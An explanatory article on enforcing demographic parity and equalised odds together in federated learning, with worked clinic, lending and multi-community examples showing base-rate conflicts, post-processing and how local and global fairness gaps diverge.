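# Enforcing demographic parity and equalised odds together in federated learning across heterogeneous communities

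## The two fairness criteria and how federated learning works

Demographic parity and equalised odds are two statistical criteria for judging whether a classifier, a trained model that outputs yes or no for each person, treats groups alike. Demographic parity requires every group to have the same share of yeses, and equalised odds requires every group to have the same error rates. Federated learning lets many organisations train one model together while each keeps its own records. Meeting both criteria in a federated model is difficult because groups usually differ in how often the true answer is yes, and the organisations also differ from one another.

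*The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a city's network of clinics, each serving a single neighbourhood. Each patient has private health data, a protected attribute such as race or gender, and an illness that is either present or absent. Suppose the clinics train a shared classifier that takes the health data and outputs yes (refer this patient for treatment) or no. Each clinic is a *community*, meaning one participant that keeps its own data. Many papers call it a "client". The same setup could describe lenders in several states, where yes means granting a loan and the true outcome is whether the borrower repays.

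### One clinic's table

A *protected group* is a set of people who share a characteristic that the law, or whoever runs the system, has chosen to protect. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, note that discrimination law names these characteristics for employment, credit and housing, and that elsewhere the choice depends on local history. They also warn that a system can wrong people who belong to two groups, such as black women, even if it wrongs neither group as a whole.

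Take a clinic with 100 patients in group A and 100 in group B, which later learns who was really ill. With invented figures, its *confusion table*, which sets the classifier's answers against the truth, looks like this:

| | A, ill | A, healthy | B, ill | B, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 40 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Not referred | 10 | 40 | 8 | 68 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 20 | 80 |

Every quantity that the two criteria use comes out of these eight counts.

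| Quantity | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group that is ill | 50/100 = 0.50 | 20/100 = 0.20 |
| Selection rate | share of the group that the classifier labels positive | 50/100 = 0.50 | 24/100 = 0.24 |
| True positive rate | share of the ill that it labels positive | 40/50 = 0.80 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | share of the healthy that it labels positive | 10/50 = 0.20 | 12/80 = 0.15 |
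| Youden's J | true positive rate minus false positive rate | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Youden's J was introduced in medical testing in 1950. A J of 1 means the test makes no errors. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, a commentary, explains that a test with a J of 0 provides no overall information. Below 0, the test is misleading. A weighted coin that gives 30% of people a yes has true and false positive rates of 0.30, so its J is 0.

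J does not depend on the base rate, but the probability that a positive result is correct does. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an HIV test that detects 99.7% of infections and gives a negative result to 98.5% of uninfected people. Where 0.24% of people carry the virus, someone who tests positive has a 13.7% chance of being infected; where 23.1% carry it, the chance is 95.2%. So two groups can have identical error rates even though a positive result is more likely to be correct in one than in the other.

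### The two complaints

A member of group B can look at the table and complain that the clinic refers half of group A and barely a quarter of group B. Nobody needs to know who was ill to make that complaint. Demographic parity is the criterion behind it:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Ŷ is the classifier's answer (1 for yes), G is the patient's group, and the bar means "among people with". An ill member of group B has a different complaint, that 8 of the 20 ill patients in that group went without a referral, against 10 of 50 in group A. This patient wants the same chance as other people in the same condition, which is what equalised odds requires:

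P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Y is the true outcome. The equation with y = 1 requires equal true positive rates, and the one with y = 0 requires equal false positive rates. The y = 1 equation alone is the weaker criterion of *equal opportunity*.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds as a better alternative to demographic parity, to which they had two objections. First, a clinic could satisfy demographic parity by referring the ill members of group A and the same percentage of group B chosen at random. This could happen unintentionally if the clinic had little data on group B. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier when the groups have different rates of illness, as in the example, where such a classifier would refer 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

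Mitchell and colleagues give reasons for leaving the outcome out anyway. Sometimes everyone would prefer a yes, whatever their true outcome. The recorded outcome may also be wrong more often for one group. For example, repayment records that cover only formal banks understate the reliability of immigrant communities that have tended to lend informally. And someone can accept the records as correct but still think the gap in base rates is unjust. The dispute seems to depend mostly on how far one trusts the "ill" columns of the table and is willing to act on them. Someone who fully accepts them has little reason to add demographic parity, while someone who doubts them should not rely on equalised odds alone. A designer who is unsure might reasonably want to enforce both in part, though with unequal base rates only an uninformative classifier meets both exactly.

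Measuring demographic parity requires only each person's group and the decision. Equalised odds also requires true outcomes, which are often missing for people who received a negative decision. A lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, a problem that Mitchell and colleagues discuss as *selective labels*. Similarly, a clinic that diagnoses only the patients it refers does not learn which of the others had the condition.

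Neither criterion can be used to determine why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations that show this. In one, the most accurate score uses a trait such as the language a person speaks at home, which predicts repayment only because it tracks group membership. In the other, the score uses wealth, which affects repayment directly. Group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both situations, so no test that uses only those three can distinguish them. Hardt and colleagues present their criterion as a way to find problems worth investigating, and say that meeting it does not prove a system fair.

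Real classifiers rarely meet either criterion exactly, so designers set a *slack*, the largest gap between groups that they will accept. The clinic's selection rates differ by 0.26, its true positive rates by 0.20 and its false positive rates by 0.05. Its classifier therefore meets demographic parity only with a slack of at least 0.26, and equalised odds only with a slack of at least 0.20.

### Federated averaging

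McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed federated learning at Google for phones, whose photos and typed messages are too private or too bulky to collect. Their algorithm, *federated averaging*, starts with a central server that sends every participant the same initial model. In the clinic network, each round then goes as follows:

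1. Each clinic trains the model on its own patients, usually for several steps, which changes the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that training adjusts).
2. Each clinic uploads its new parameters to the server.
3. The server averages them, giving each clinic a weight in proportion to its number of patients.
4. The server returns the averaged model to the clinics, and the next round begins.

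Say three clinics have 200, 600 and 1,200 patients, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If they upload the values 1, 2 and 3 for some parameter, the new shared value is 2.5. The largest clinic has the most influence on the model.

Step 4 matters because averaging can fail badly if the models did not start from the same place. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The averaged network performed badly when the two had different random starting points, but when they shared one, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. When the clients are phones, the server picks a random fraction of them for each round. Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues (2025) note in *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* that when the clients are a few large institutions, such as hospitals, all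 of them have to take part in every round.

Each clinic shares only model parameters and keeps its patient records, including health data, group membership and outcomes. This lowers the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, because neural networks can memorise training data. Malpetti and colleagues describe leaks through the updates, the finished model's parameters and its answers. Keeping the records local also makes fairness harder to check, since neither the server nor any single clinic can see the confusion table for all the clinics combined. Checking a criterion across them therefore takes a further exchange of information.

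A shared model does not help every participant equally. In *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction*, Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025) compared federated with purely local models for 17,022 patients in 21 Brazilian hospitals. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. Federated averaging of a small neural network raised AUC by 0.06 on average. The smallest hospital, with 86 patients, gained 0.35, while another lost 0.09, and for most hospitals the uncertainty range included no gain. The study compared hospitals, not protected groups, but a fairness figure for a whole network could hide a problem at one site in the same way.

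Fairness can therefore be measured at two levels. A *global criterion* compares the protected groups across the pooled population of all communities, and a *local criterion* makes the same comparison inside one community. A model can pass at one level and fail at the other. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *FedFACT* that a hospital network needs both, because the global criterion improves results for disadvantaged groups across the network, while each hospital uses the model on its own patients and has its own legal duties. Duan and colleagues accordingly set one slack for the network and a separate one for each clinic in their 2025 paper on the clinic network.

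### Correcting a finished model

Federated averaging minimises prediction error without enforcing either fairness criterion. One remedy, called *post-processing*, is to change the trained model's outputs and leave the training as it is. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this for equalised odds, using a geometric method that is easiest to follow as a picture.

A classifier's performance on one group can be plotted as a point in a square, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. A perfect classifier sits at the top left corner, (0, 1). At the bottom left, (0, 0), the clinic refers nobody, and at the top right, (1, 1), it refers everybody. Rules that carry no information, such as the coin, lie on the diagonal between those two corners, and a point's J is its vertical height above that diagonal. The clinic's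 classifier sits at (0.20, 0.80) for group A and (0.15, 0.60) for group B. Equalised odds holds when the two groups' points coincide.

The clinic can move a group's point by mixing the classifier with a constant answer. If it follows the classifier for some of group A, picked at random, and refuses the rest, the point moves in a straight line towards (0, 0). If it says yes to the rest instead, the point moves towards (1, 1). The clinic could also reverse some of the answers, which moves the point towards (0.80, 0.20), the mirror image of the original through the centre of the square. The points it can reach in these ways fill a region with corners (0, 0), (0.20, 0.80), (1, 1) and (0.80, 0.20). Hardt and colleagues prove that rules using only the classifier's answer and the person's group can reach exactly the points in this region.

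Two *correction probabilities* fix the position for each group: p, the chance of keeping a yes, and q, the chance of changing a no into a yes. The new rates are

new true positive rate = p × (true positive rate) + q × (1 − true positive rate)

new false positive rate = p × (false positive rate) + q × (1 − false positive rate)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives new J = (p − q) × old J. Since p − q cannot exceed 1, this correction cannot increase a positive J. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, and therefore to have the same J, so enforcing it this way leaves both with a J no higher than the worse-served group started with.

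In the example, group B's region lies entirely inside group A's. If the clinic counts all errors equally, the best point that both groups can reach is group B's own, (0.15, 0.60). Group A reaches it with p = 0.75 and q = 0, so the clinic cancels one in four of group A's referrals at random. Expected errors rise from 40 to 47.5 among the 200 patients. Ten ill people in group A whom the classifier had correctly identified lose their referrals, and nobody in group B benefits. Selection rates are now 37.5% and 24%, so demographic parity still fails. If a missed illness is more than about four times as bad as a needless referral, the best common point is instead the top right corner, and the clinic should refer everyone.

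Hardt and colleagues defend this levelling down because poor prediction for a minority now hurts the decision maker, who has an incentive to invest in better data and features. That seems a decent argument for a lender, whose profits suffer, although the paper concedes that creditworthy people in every group find loans slightly harder to get. The argument is weaker for the clinic, where much of the harm falls on ill patients. Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only once better data and features are no longer an option.

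Their test used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute, and assumed a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. A single cutoff for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The outcome was default on any account, which is far more common than default on a new loan, so the ranking is more informative than the exact percentages.

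Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained about 11,000 models on survey data, many with more elaborate fairness methods, and found that post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat the rest at every level of slack. None of those models was federated, but Duan, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Fair Federated Learning*, applied post-processing to federated models. They gave each group in each community its own correction probabilities, though they targeted equal opportunity and equal accuracy across communities.

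Post-processing suits the federated setting because it needs little data. Hardt and colleagues observe that the correction requires only aggregate information and no change to the training pipeline. For each clinic, that information is the eight counts in its confusion table.

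## Checking how far the two criteria conflict in the data

Before correcting a model, it helps to work out how useful any classifier could be while meeting both criteria. This takes only the groups' base rates and some arithmetic. The simplest case is a single pool of records, such as the clinic's 200 patients.

### Where the conflict comes from

Some of a group's yeses go to people whose true outcome is positive, and the rest go to people whose true outcome is negative. If the group's base rate is p, the positives are a share p of the group and get a yes at the true positive rate (TPR). The negatives are the remaining 1 − p and get a yes at the false positive rate (FPR). So

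selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Since J is TPR − FPR, this is the same as

selection rate = FPR + p × J

For group A in the clinic, that gives 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.50, and for group B it gives 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.24, as in the clinic's table.

Now suppose that equalised odds holds exactly. Both groups have the same FPR and the same J, so the FPR cancels when we subtract one selection rate from the other:

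selection rate of A − selection rate of B = (p_A − p_B) × J

Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero, so both criteria can hold exactly only if the base rates are equal or J is zero. The clinic's corrected classifier had a J of 0.45 in both groups, and the base rates differ by 0.30. Its selection rates, 37.5% and 24%, therefore differ by 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135, or 13.5 percentage points.

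Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) call the result well known in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* and credit it to Solon Barocas and colleagues in 2017. It applies to outcomes with two values, such as ill or healthy; with three or more, the criteria can sometimes hold together. Zhao and colleagues also note that a classifier that meets equalised odds cannot have a larger gap in selection rates than the gap in base rates, which follows from J never exceeding 1. If the base rates differ by less than the parity slack, a classifier that meets equalised odds therefore also meets demographic parity within that slack.

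*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) reaches the same result geometrically, plotting the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. For a fixed selection rate, say 30%, the points that give a group that rate lie on a straight line with slope 1 − 1/p, which is −1 for group A and −4 for group B. Both lines pass through (0.30, 0.30), because selecting people at random with probability 0.30 gives any group true and false positive rates of 0.30. Lines with different slopes cross only once, so this is the only point the two groups can share, and J is zero there.

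### How much slack buys

In practice, we need to know how large J can be for a given slack. *Parity slack* is the slack on selection rates, and *odds slack* is the slack on true and false positive rates.

Imagine first that group A had group B's error rates. Its selection rate would be FPR_B + p_A × J_B, which differs from group B's by (p_A − p_B) × J_B. Whatever else separates the two selection rates must come from the difference in error rates:

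selection rate of A − selection rate of B = (p_A − p_B) × J_B + [p_A × (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p_A) × (FPR_A − FPR_B)]

The square bracket is a weighted average of two gaps, neither of which can exceed the odds slack in either direction. The left-hand side cannot exceed the parity slack. So the base-rate gap times J_B is at most the sum of the two slacks, and

J ≤ (parity slack + odds slack) / base-rate gap

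Swapping the groups gives the same ceiling for J_A, so it applies to each group separately.

| Base-rate gap | Ceiling on J, both slacks 0.02 | Ceiling on J, both slacks 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | no limit |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The clinic is in the bottom row. With a slack of 0.05 on each criterion, no classifier can have a J above 0.33 in either group. A J of 0.33 could mean referring 53% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. The existing classifier has a J of 0.60 in group A and 0.45 in group B, so J would fall in both groups. To keep a J of 0.45 in both, the clinic would need slacks that add up to at least 0.135.

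Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, treats a gap in selection rates below 0.1 as broadly acceptable, a research convention with no legal force. If the clinic accepted this looser standard on both criteria, the ceiling would be 0.67, above anything its classifier achieves now. Bell (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, similarly argues that, with a small margin of error, many models meet both equal error rates and predictive parity, even when base rates differ moderately. How far this holds for demographic parity and equalised odds depends on the ratio of slack to base-rate gap.

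A given model may not reach the ceiling. For a model to reach it, the group with the lower base rate must have both a higher TPR and a higher FPR than the other group, each by the full odds slack, and the underlying model must be accurate enough to allow this. The formula also slightly overstates the ceiling near 1. For example, with a base-rate gap of 0.10 and slacks of 0.05, a perfect classifier fails demographic parity, and the real limit is about 0.95.

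Real datasets vary a great deal. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, list base rates for several that fairness researchers often use, from which the ceilings follow:

| Dataset and positive outcome | Groups | Base rates | Ceiling, both slacks 0.02 | Ceiling, both slacks 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income above $50,000 | men / women | 0.31 / 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
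| Adult, income above $50,000 | married / not married | 0.45 / 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| German, good credit risk | over 25 / 25 or under | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Compas, no recorded reoffence | Caucasian / African-American | 0.61 / 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Folktables, in employment | Caucasian / other | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.63 | no limit |
| NIH, chest disease present | men / women | 0.41 / 0.40 | no limit | no limit |

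The conflict hardly matters for the chest images. For Adult, it depends on the protected attribute. J can reach 0.50 if the groups are men and women, but only about half that if they are married and unmarried people. When there are more than two groups, each group's maximum J depends on the largest gap between its base rate and any other group's.

Base rates estimated from small samples are imprecise. With 100 patients per group, a 95% interval for the clinic's base-rate gap runs from about 0.17 to 0.43, so the clinic's ceiling at slacks of 0.05 could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. Very small groups can also distort the other measurements. Narla's Compas test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and one model's largest gap in error rates fell from 1.00 to 0.30 once Narla dropped groups of fewer than 30 people.

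### A mortgage example

Bargh and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an invented bank that has 8,000 mortgage applications and too few staff to investigate them all. A classifier preselects the applicants who seem likely to repay on time. Of the 6,000 applicants from the experienced workforce, 2,000 would repay, a base rate of 0.33. Of the 2,000 young applicants, who are the protected group, 200 would repay, a base rate of 0.10. The bank can run its classifier at four operating points. In each cell, the figure before the slash is for experienced applicants and the figure after it is for young applicants.

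| Point | TPR | FPR | Selection rate | J | Criterion it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0 / 0 | none |
| B | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.43 / 0.34 | 0.40 / 0.40 | demographic parity |
| C | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.26 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.60 / 0.44 | equalised odds (false positive rates) |
| D | 0.45 / 0.80 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.15 / 0.50 | equalised odds (true positive rates) |

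Point A meets every criterion, but only because the classifier there does no better than choosing applicants at random. Applicants have a 30% chance of being preselected whether or not they would repay. Of the 1,800 experienced applicants the bank preselects, 600 would repay, the same one in three as among all experienced applicants.

At point B the classifier is informative and its error rates are equal across groups, so the selection rates must differ by 0.233 × 0.40 = 0.093, which exceeds a parity slack of 0.05. The bank could fix this without lowering J, because the ceiling at slacks of 0.05 is 0.10 / 0.233 = 0.43, just above its current J of 0.40. If it moved experienced applicants to a TPR of 0.65 and an FPR of 0.25 and left young applicants unchanged, the selection rates would be 0.38 and 0.34, and the gaps in selection rate, TPR and FPR would all be within 0.05. This assumes that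 J stays at 0.40 when the cutoff moves, which a real bank would have to check.

Bargh and colleagues stress that selection rates can differ even when the model treats everyone the same. If a score is equally accurate in both groups and the bank applies one cutoff to everybody, equalised odds holds, but the selection rates differ purely because the base rates do.

### Why there is always a solution

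An optimiser asked to enforce both criteria will never report that no solution exists, even when the criteria conflict, because constant classifiers satisfy both exactly whatever the base rates. A classifier that accepts everyone has a selection rate, TPR and FPR of 1 in every group, and one that rejects everyone has 0 for all three. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) uses constant predictors to show how easily a classifier can satisfy demographic parity. It also proves that, under exact demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap, so parity limits accuracy when base rates differ, even without equalised odds.

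A designer who sets very tight slacks will therefore get a solution with excellent fairness figures, and can detect the problem only by checking J or who receives positive predictions. Narla gives a lending example, with loan default as the positive prediction and income quartile as the protected attribute. The original model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income quartile as for the highest. A post-processing tool that enforced demographic parity brought this ratio to 0.97 by raising the predicted default rate from under 4% to about 40% in every quartile, although only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. Some of the rise came from the tool's objective, which weighs errors differently from the original model, and Narla did not separate this effect from that of the parity constraint. The classifier may still have carried some information, but the ratio alone would not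 have shown that the lender now flagged twice as many people as actually default.

### Keeping one half of equalised odds

The conflict depends on equalising both error rates. If a designer gives up one of them, useful classifiers come back into reach.

Demographic parity can be combined with equal opportunity, which requires only the true positive rates to match. In principle, the clinic could refer all 50 ill members of group A and all 20 ill members of group B. That would be half of group A, so to refer half of group B, the clinic would also have to refer 30 of its healthy members. Both groups would then have a TPR of 1 and a selection rate of 0.50, but J would be 1 in group A and 0.625 in group B, where the FPR would be 0.375. Point C for the bank is a less idealised example. There the bank approves 70% of reliable applicants in both groups, along with 26% of unreliable young applicants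 and only 10% of unreliable experienced ones.

Demographic parity can also hold with equal false positive rates alone, but when the two base rates add up to less than 1, this limits the worse-off group's J more than equal true positive rates do. The FPR cancels again, so p_A × J_A must equal p_B × J_B, and the group with the higher base rate must have the lower J. In the clinic, J for group A could be at most 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40, even with perfect predictions for group B. At the bank's point D, the classifier misses 55% of the experienced applicants who would repay, against 20% of the young ones. The highest possible J for the worse-off group at the bank is 0.74 with equal true positive rates and 0.30 with equal false positive rates.

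### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

The base rates so far have described people's true condition, but in practice they are calculated from records, which may be wrong. Ceccon and colleagues define *label bias* as the share of truly positive people in the disadvantaged group whom the data record as negative. Suppose the clinic's records are correct for group A, but half of the ill members of group B never received a diagnosis. Then 40 members of group B are ill, not the recorded 20. The true base-rate gap is 0.10 rather than 0.30, which raises the ceiling at slacks of 0.05 from 0.33 to 1.00.

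Label bias also distorts the error rates. Suppose a new classifier finds 80% of the ill and wrongly refers 20% of the healthy in both groups, so it truly meets equalised odds. In group B it refers 32 ill people and 12 healthy ones. If the missing diagnoses are unrelated to the classifier's answers, 16 of those 32 ill people are recorded as healthy. The records then show 28 false positives among 80 healthy people, an FPR of 0.35 against 0.20 in group A. A clinic that enforced equalised odds using these records would make fewer referrals in group B, even though more than half of the apparent false positives there are ill.

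The identity is arithmetic, so it still holds for recorded outcomes. But part of the conflict it measures may come from recording errors, which affect equalised odds but not demographic parity. A low ceiling is therefore suspect when there are signs that one group's positives go unrecorded, though those signs don't show that it is wrong. Someone who already prefers demographic parity could easily give this argument too much weight.

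Ceccon and colleagues tested how much label bias matters by deliberately damaging training data. In some runs they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group, and in others they flipped some of its positive labels to negative. They then measured fairness on unaltered test data. Flipping labels did more harm than removing people, especially when other features made it easy to guess a person's group. The test data still contain any errors the original collectors made, so the experiment measures only the effect of the added bias.

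This problem is hard to avoid in criminal justice. If police are more likely to re-arrest members of one group for the same conduct, that group will look more criminal in the data, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) vary the assumed error in arrest records for each group and recompute the fairness results. On two real datasets, even small biases put the original conclusions in doubt. The same can be done for a base-rate gap. In the Compas figures above, 39% of Caucasian and 52% of African-American defendants have a recorded reoffence. The true rates would be equal if the records missed a quarter of Caucasian reoffenders and no African-American ones. That difference in detection is large and may or may not be realistic, but a smaller one would still raise the ceiling noticeably.

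Selective observation can also make the conflict look smaller than it is. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants in each group, of whom 50 in group A and 20 in group B would repay. The lender accepts 50 from group A, of whom 30 repay, and 20 from group B, of whom 12 repay. The recorded repayment rate is 0.60 in both groups, so the criteria seem not to conflict. If the lender instead counted everyone it refused as a defaulter, the base rates would be 0.30 and 0.12, a gap of 0.18 when the true gap is 0.30. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar assumption for bail decisions and consider it unlikely to hold. A sensible check is to calculate the ceiling under several assumptions about the missing outcomes and see whether the decision would change.

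Some bodies test for fairness without using outcome data. Bargh and colleagues describe a Dutch review of how officials chose students for checks on their government grants. The review compared each group's share of the selected students with its share of the population, which they prove is equivalent to testing for demographic parity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends the same test for profiling systems that pick people for investigation, and its framework does not explicitly mention error rates. A system can fail this test and still meet equalised odds, as at the bank's point B, where young people make up 25% of applicants but 21% of those preselected. Bargh and colleagues want reviewers to look for a base-rate difference before they draw conclusions from the test. That seems right, although base-rate estimates in these settings will often be guesses.

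Base rates also change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) considers a disease that becomes more common in one group while its symptoms stay the same. The classifier's error rates don't change, so equalised odds still holds if it held before, but the group's selection rate changes by J times the change in its base rate. If illness in group B rose from 20% to 30%, the original classifier would refer 28.5% of the group instead of 24%. A classifier that met demographic parity before such a shift will generally fail it afterwards, unless it was uninformative or the changes in the groups offset each other. A ceiling calculated from last year's base rates may also be out of date.

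The classifier itself may cause the change. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who decide whether to comply with a rule partly because of how a classifier will treat them. An institution could first equalise the error rates, then set the fines or benefits for each group so that both groups comply equally often. The groups would then have identical confusion tables, so demographic parity would also hold. However, two people who receive the same decision could face different fines because they belong to different groups.

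## Working out what separate communities change

The calculations so far have used a single pool of records. A federated network has one pool for each community, plus the combined population, which no single party can see. Two groups may have equal base rates in every community but unequal ones overall, or the other way round. A designer therefore has to check for a conflict in each community and again in the network as a whole.

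### How local rates combine

A global rate is a weighted average of local rates, and each kind of rate has its own weights. Write C for the community, and G, Y and Ŷ for group, true outcome and decision as before. For a group g, summing over all communities c,

global selection rate = Σ P(C = c | G = g) × (selection rate of g in c)

global true positive rate = Σ P(C = c | Y = 1, G = g) × (true positive rate of g in c)

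global false positive rate = Σ P(C = c | Y = 0, G = g) × (false positive rate of g in c)

In the global rates, a clinic's selection rate for group A is weighted by its share of the city's group A patients, its true positive rate by its share of those who are ill, and its false positive rate by its share of those who are healthy. Federated averaging instead weights a clinic by all its records. A small clinic that treats most of a small group therefore has little influence on the shared model, even though its error rates largely determine that group's global error rates.

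*FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) uses the second formula to find the global gap in true positive rates. Each community computes its own term, and the server adds them up. A community with no positives in one of the groups has no local gap, because one of the two rates is undefined, but its patients still count towards the global rate.

Local gaps alone are not enough for this calculation, because the two groups generally have different weights. Communities have to share some information about each group separately. Wang, Lee and colleagues prove in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) that no linear combination of local gaps always gives the global gap. Rychener, Kuhn and Hu prove a similar result in *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking* (2025) for penalties that compare whole distributions of predictions.

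### Two fair communities in an unfair network

Suppose community 1 has 800 people from group 0 and 200 from group 1, and half of each group is positive. Community 2 has 200 people from group 0 and 800 from group 1, and a fifth of each group is positive. The classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for both groups in both communities.

| | Community 1, group 0 | Community 1, group 1 | Community 2, group 0 | Community 2, group 1 |
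|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Positives | 400 | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| True positives | 320 | 80 | 32 | 128 |
| False positives | 80 | 20 | 32 | 128 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Both criteria hold exactly inside each community, and the classifier is informative, with a J of 0.6. In the pooled records, group 0 has 440 positives among 1,000 people and group 1 has 260 among 1,000, so the base rates are 0.44 and 0.26. The classifier selects 464 people from group 0 and 356 from group 1. The global selection gap is 0.108, which is the pooled base-rate gap of 0.18 times J.

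The weights explain where the gap comes from:

| Weight on community 1 | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Among all members, for the selection rate | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Among positives, for the true positive rate | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Among negatives, for the false positive rate | 0.71 | 0.14 |

Group 0's global selection rate comes mostly from community 1's rate of 0.50, and group 1's comes mostly from community 2's rate of 0.32. Global equalised odds still holds because the true and false positive rates being averaged are identical, so the weights don't affect the result.

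With two communities and the same error rates everywhere, the gap is the product of three numbers: the difference between the groups in the share that belongs to community 1 (0.6), the difference between the communities' base rates (0.3), and J (0.6). This gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108. If any of the three were zero, there would be no gap.

Global equalised odds can fail in the same way if error rates differ between communities. Suppose scores run higher in community 1, so that both groups there have a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, while in community 2 both groups have rates of 0.7 and 0.1. Local equalised odds holds in each community, but the global true positive rates are 0.88 for group 0 and 0.78 for group 1, and the global false positive rates are 0.24 and 0.13.

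### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a population can vanish or reverse in the whole. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) describes a well-known case from admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but individual departments showed no comparable pattern against women. The difference arose largely because women and men applied to different departments.

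Wang and colleagues simplify the case to two invented departments. One admits 20% of its applicants and the other 80%, regardless of gender. If 90 women and 10 men apply to the stricter department, and 10 women and 90 men to the other, the college admits 26% of women and 74% of men.

Local gaps can also cancel, so a model can select two groups at equal rates overall but at different rates within each community. Rychener and colleagues give an example with two communities. In the first, the model's scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for one group and on 1 for the other. In the second, the groups are swapped. The two groups have identical score distributions when the communities are pooled, but with a cutoff of 0.5, each community selects 31% of one group and 69% of the other.

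Wang and colleagues prove that there is no general limit on how far apart the community and global gaps can be. For any value up to 1, some model and data give zero gaps in every community and a global gap at least that large, and the reverse is also possible.

In a particular network, though, the distance does have a limit, which follows from splitting the gap in two:

global gap = Σ (group 1's weight on c) × (local gap in c) + Σ (group 0's weight on c − group 1's weight on c) × (group 0's rate in c)

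Each gap is group 0's rate minus group 1's. The first sum is an average of local gaps, so it cannot exceed the local slack. The second sum is at most the difference in weights times the spread of group 0's rate across communities. The difference in weights is the share of one group that would have to change communities to match the other group's distribution. In the example, the local gaps are zero and the second sum reaches its limit of 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.108.

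Wang and colleagues give a limit on the gap that depends only on the data, so a designer can compute it before training. For demographic parity, the limit is the local slack plus the largest relative difference between a community's ratio of the two groups and the network's ratio. It works well when the communities are nearly alike. If one community were split 52 to 48 and the other 48 to 52, the added term would be 0.083. In the 800/200 example the added term is 3, which makes the limit useless because no gap can exceed 1.

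Experiments on real data show the same separation. Duan and colleagues corrected federated models with a slack of 0.01 at the global level only, at the local level only, or at both. The communities were people with and without a PhD for the income data, the 50 US states for the insurance data, and five age bands for the images of skin lesions. Each cell below gives the average local gap before the slash and the global gap after it.

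| Data and criterion | No correction | Global slack only | Local slack only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, demographic parity | 0.287 / 0.226 | 0.155 / 0.003 | 0.044 / 0.023 |
| Insurance, equal opportunity | 0.103 / 0.062 | 0.163 / 0.001 | 0.048 / 0.020 |
| Skin lesions, equalised odds over four diagnoses | 0.421 / 0.198 | 0.241 / 0.048 | 0.116 / 0.161 |

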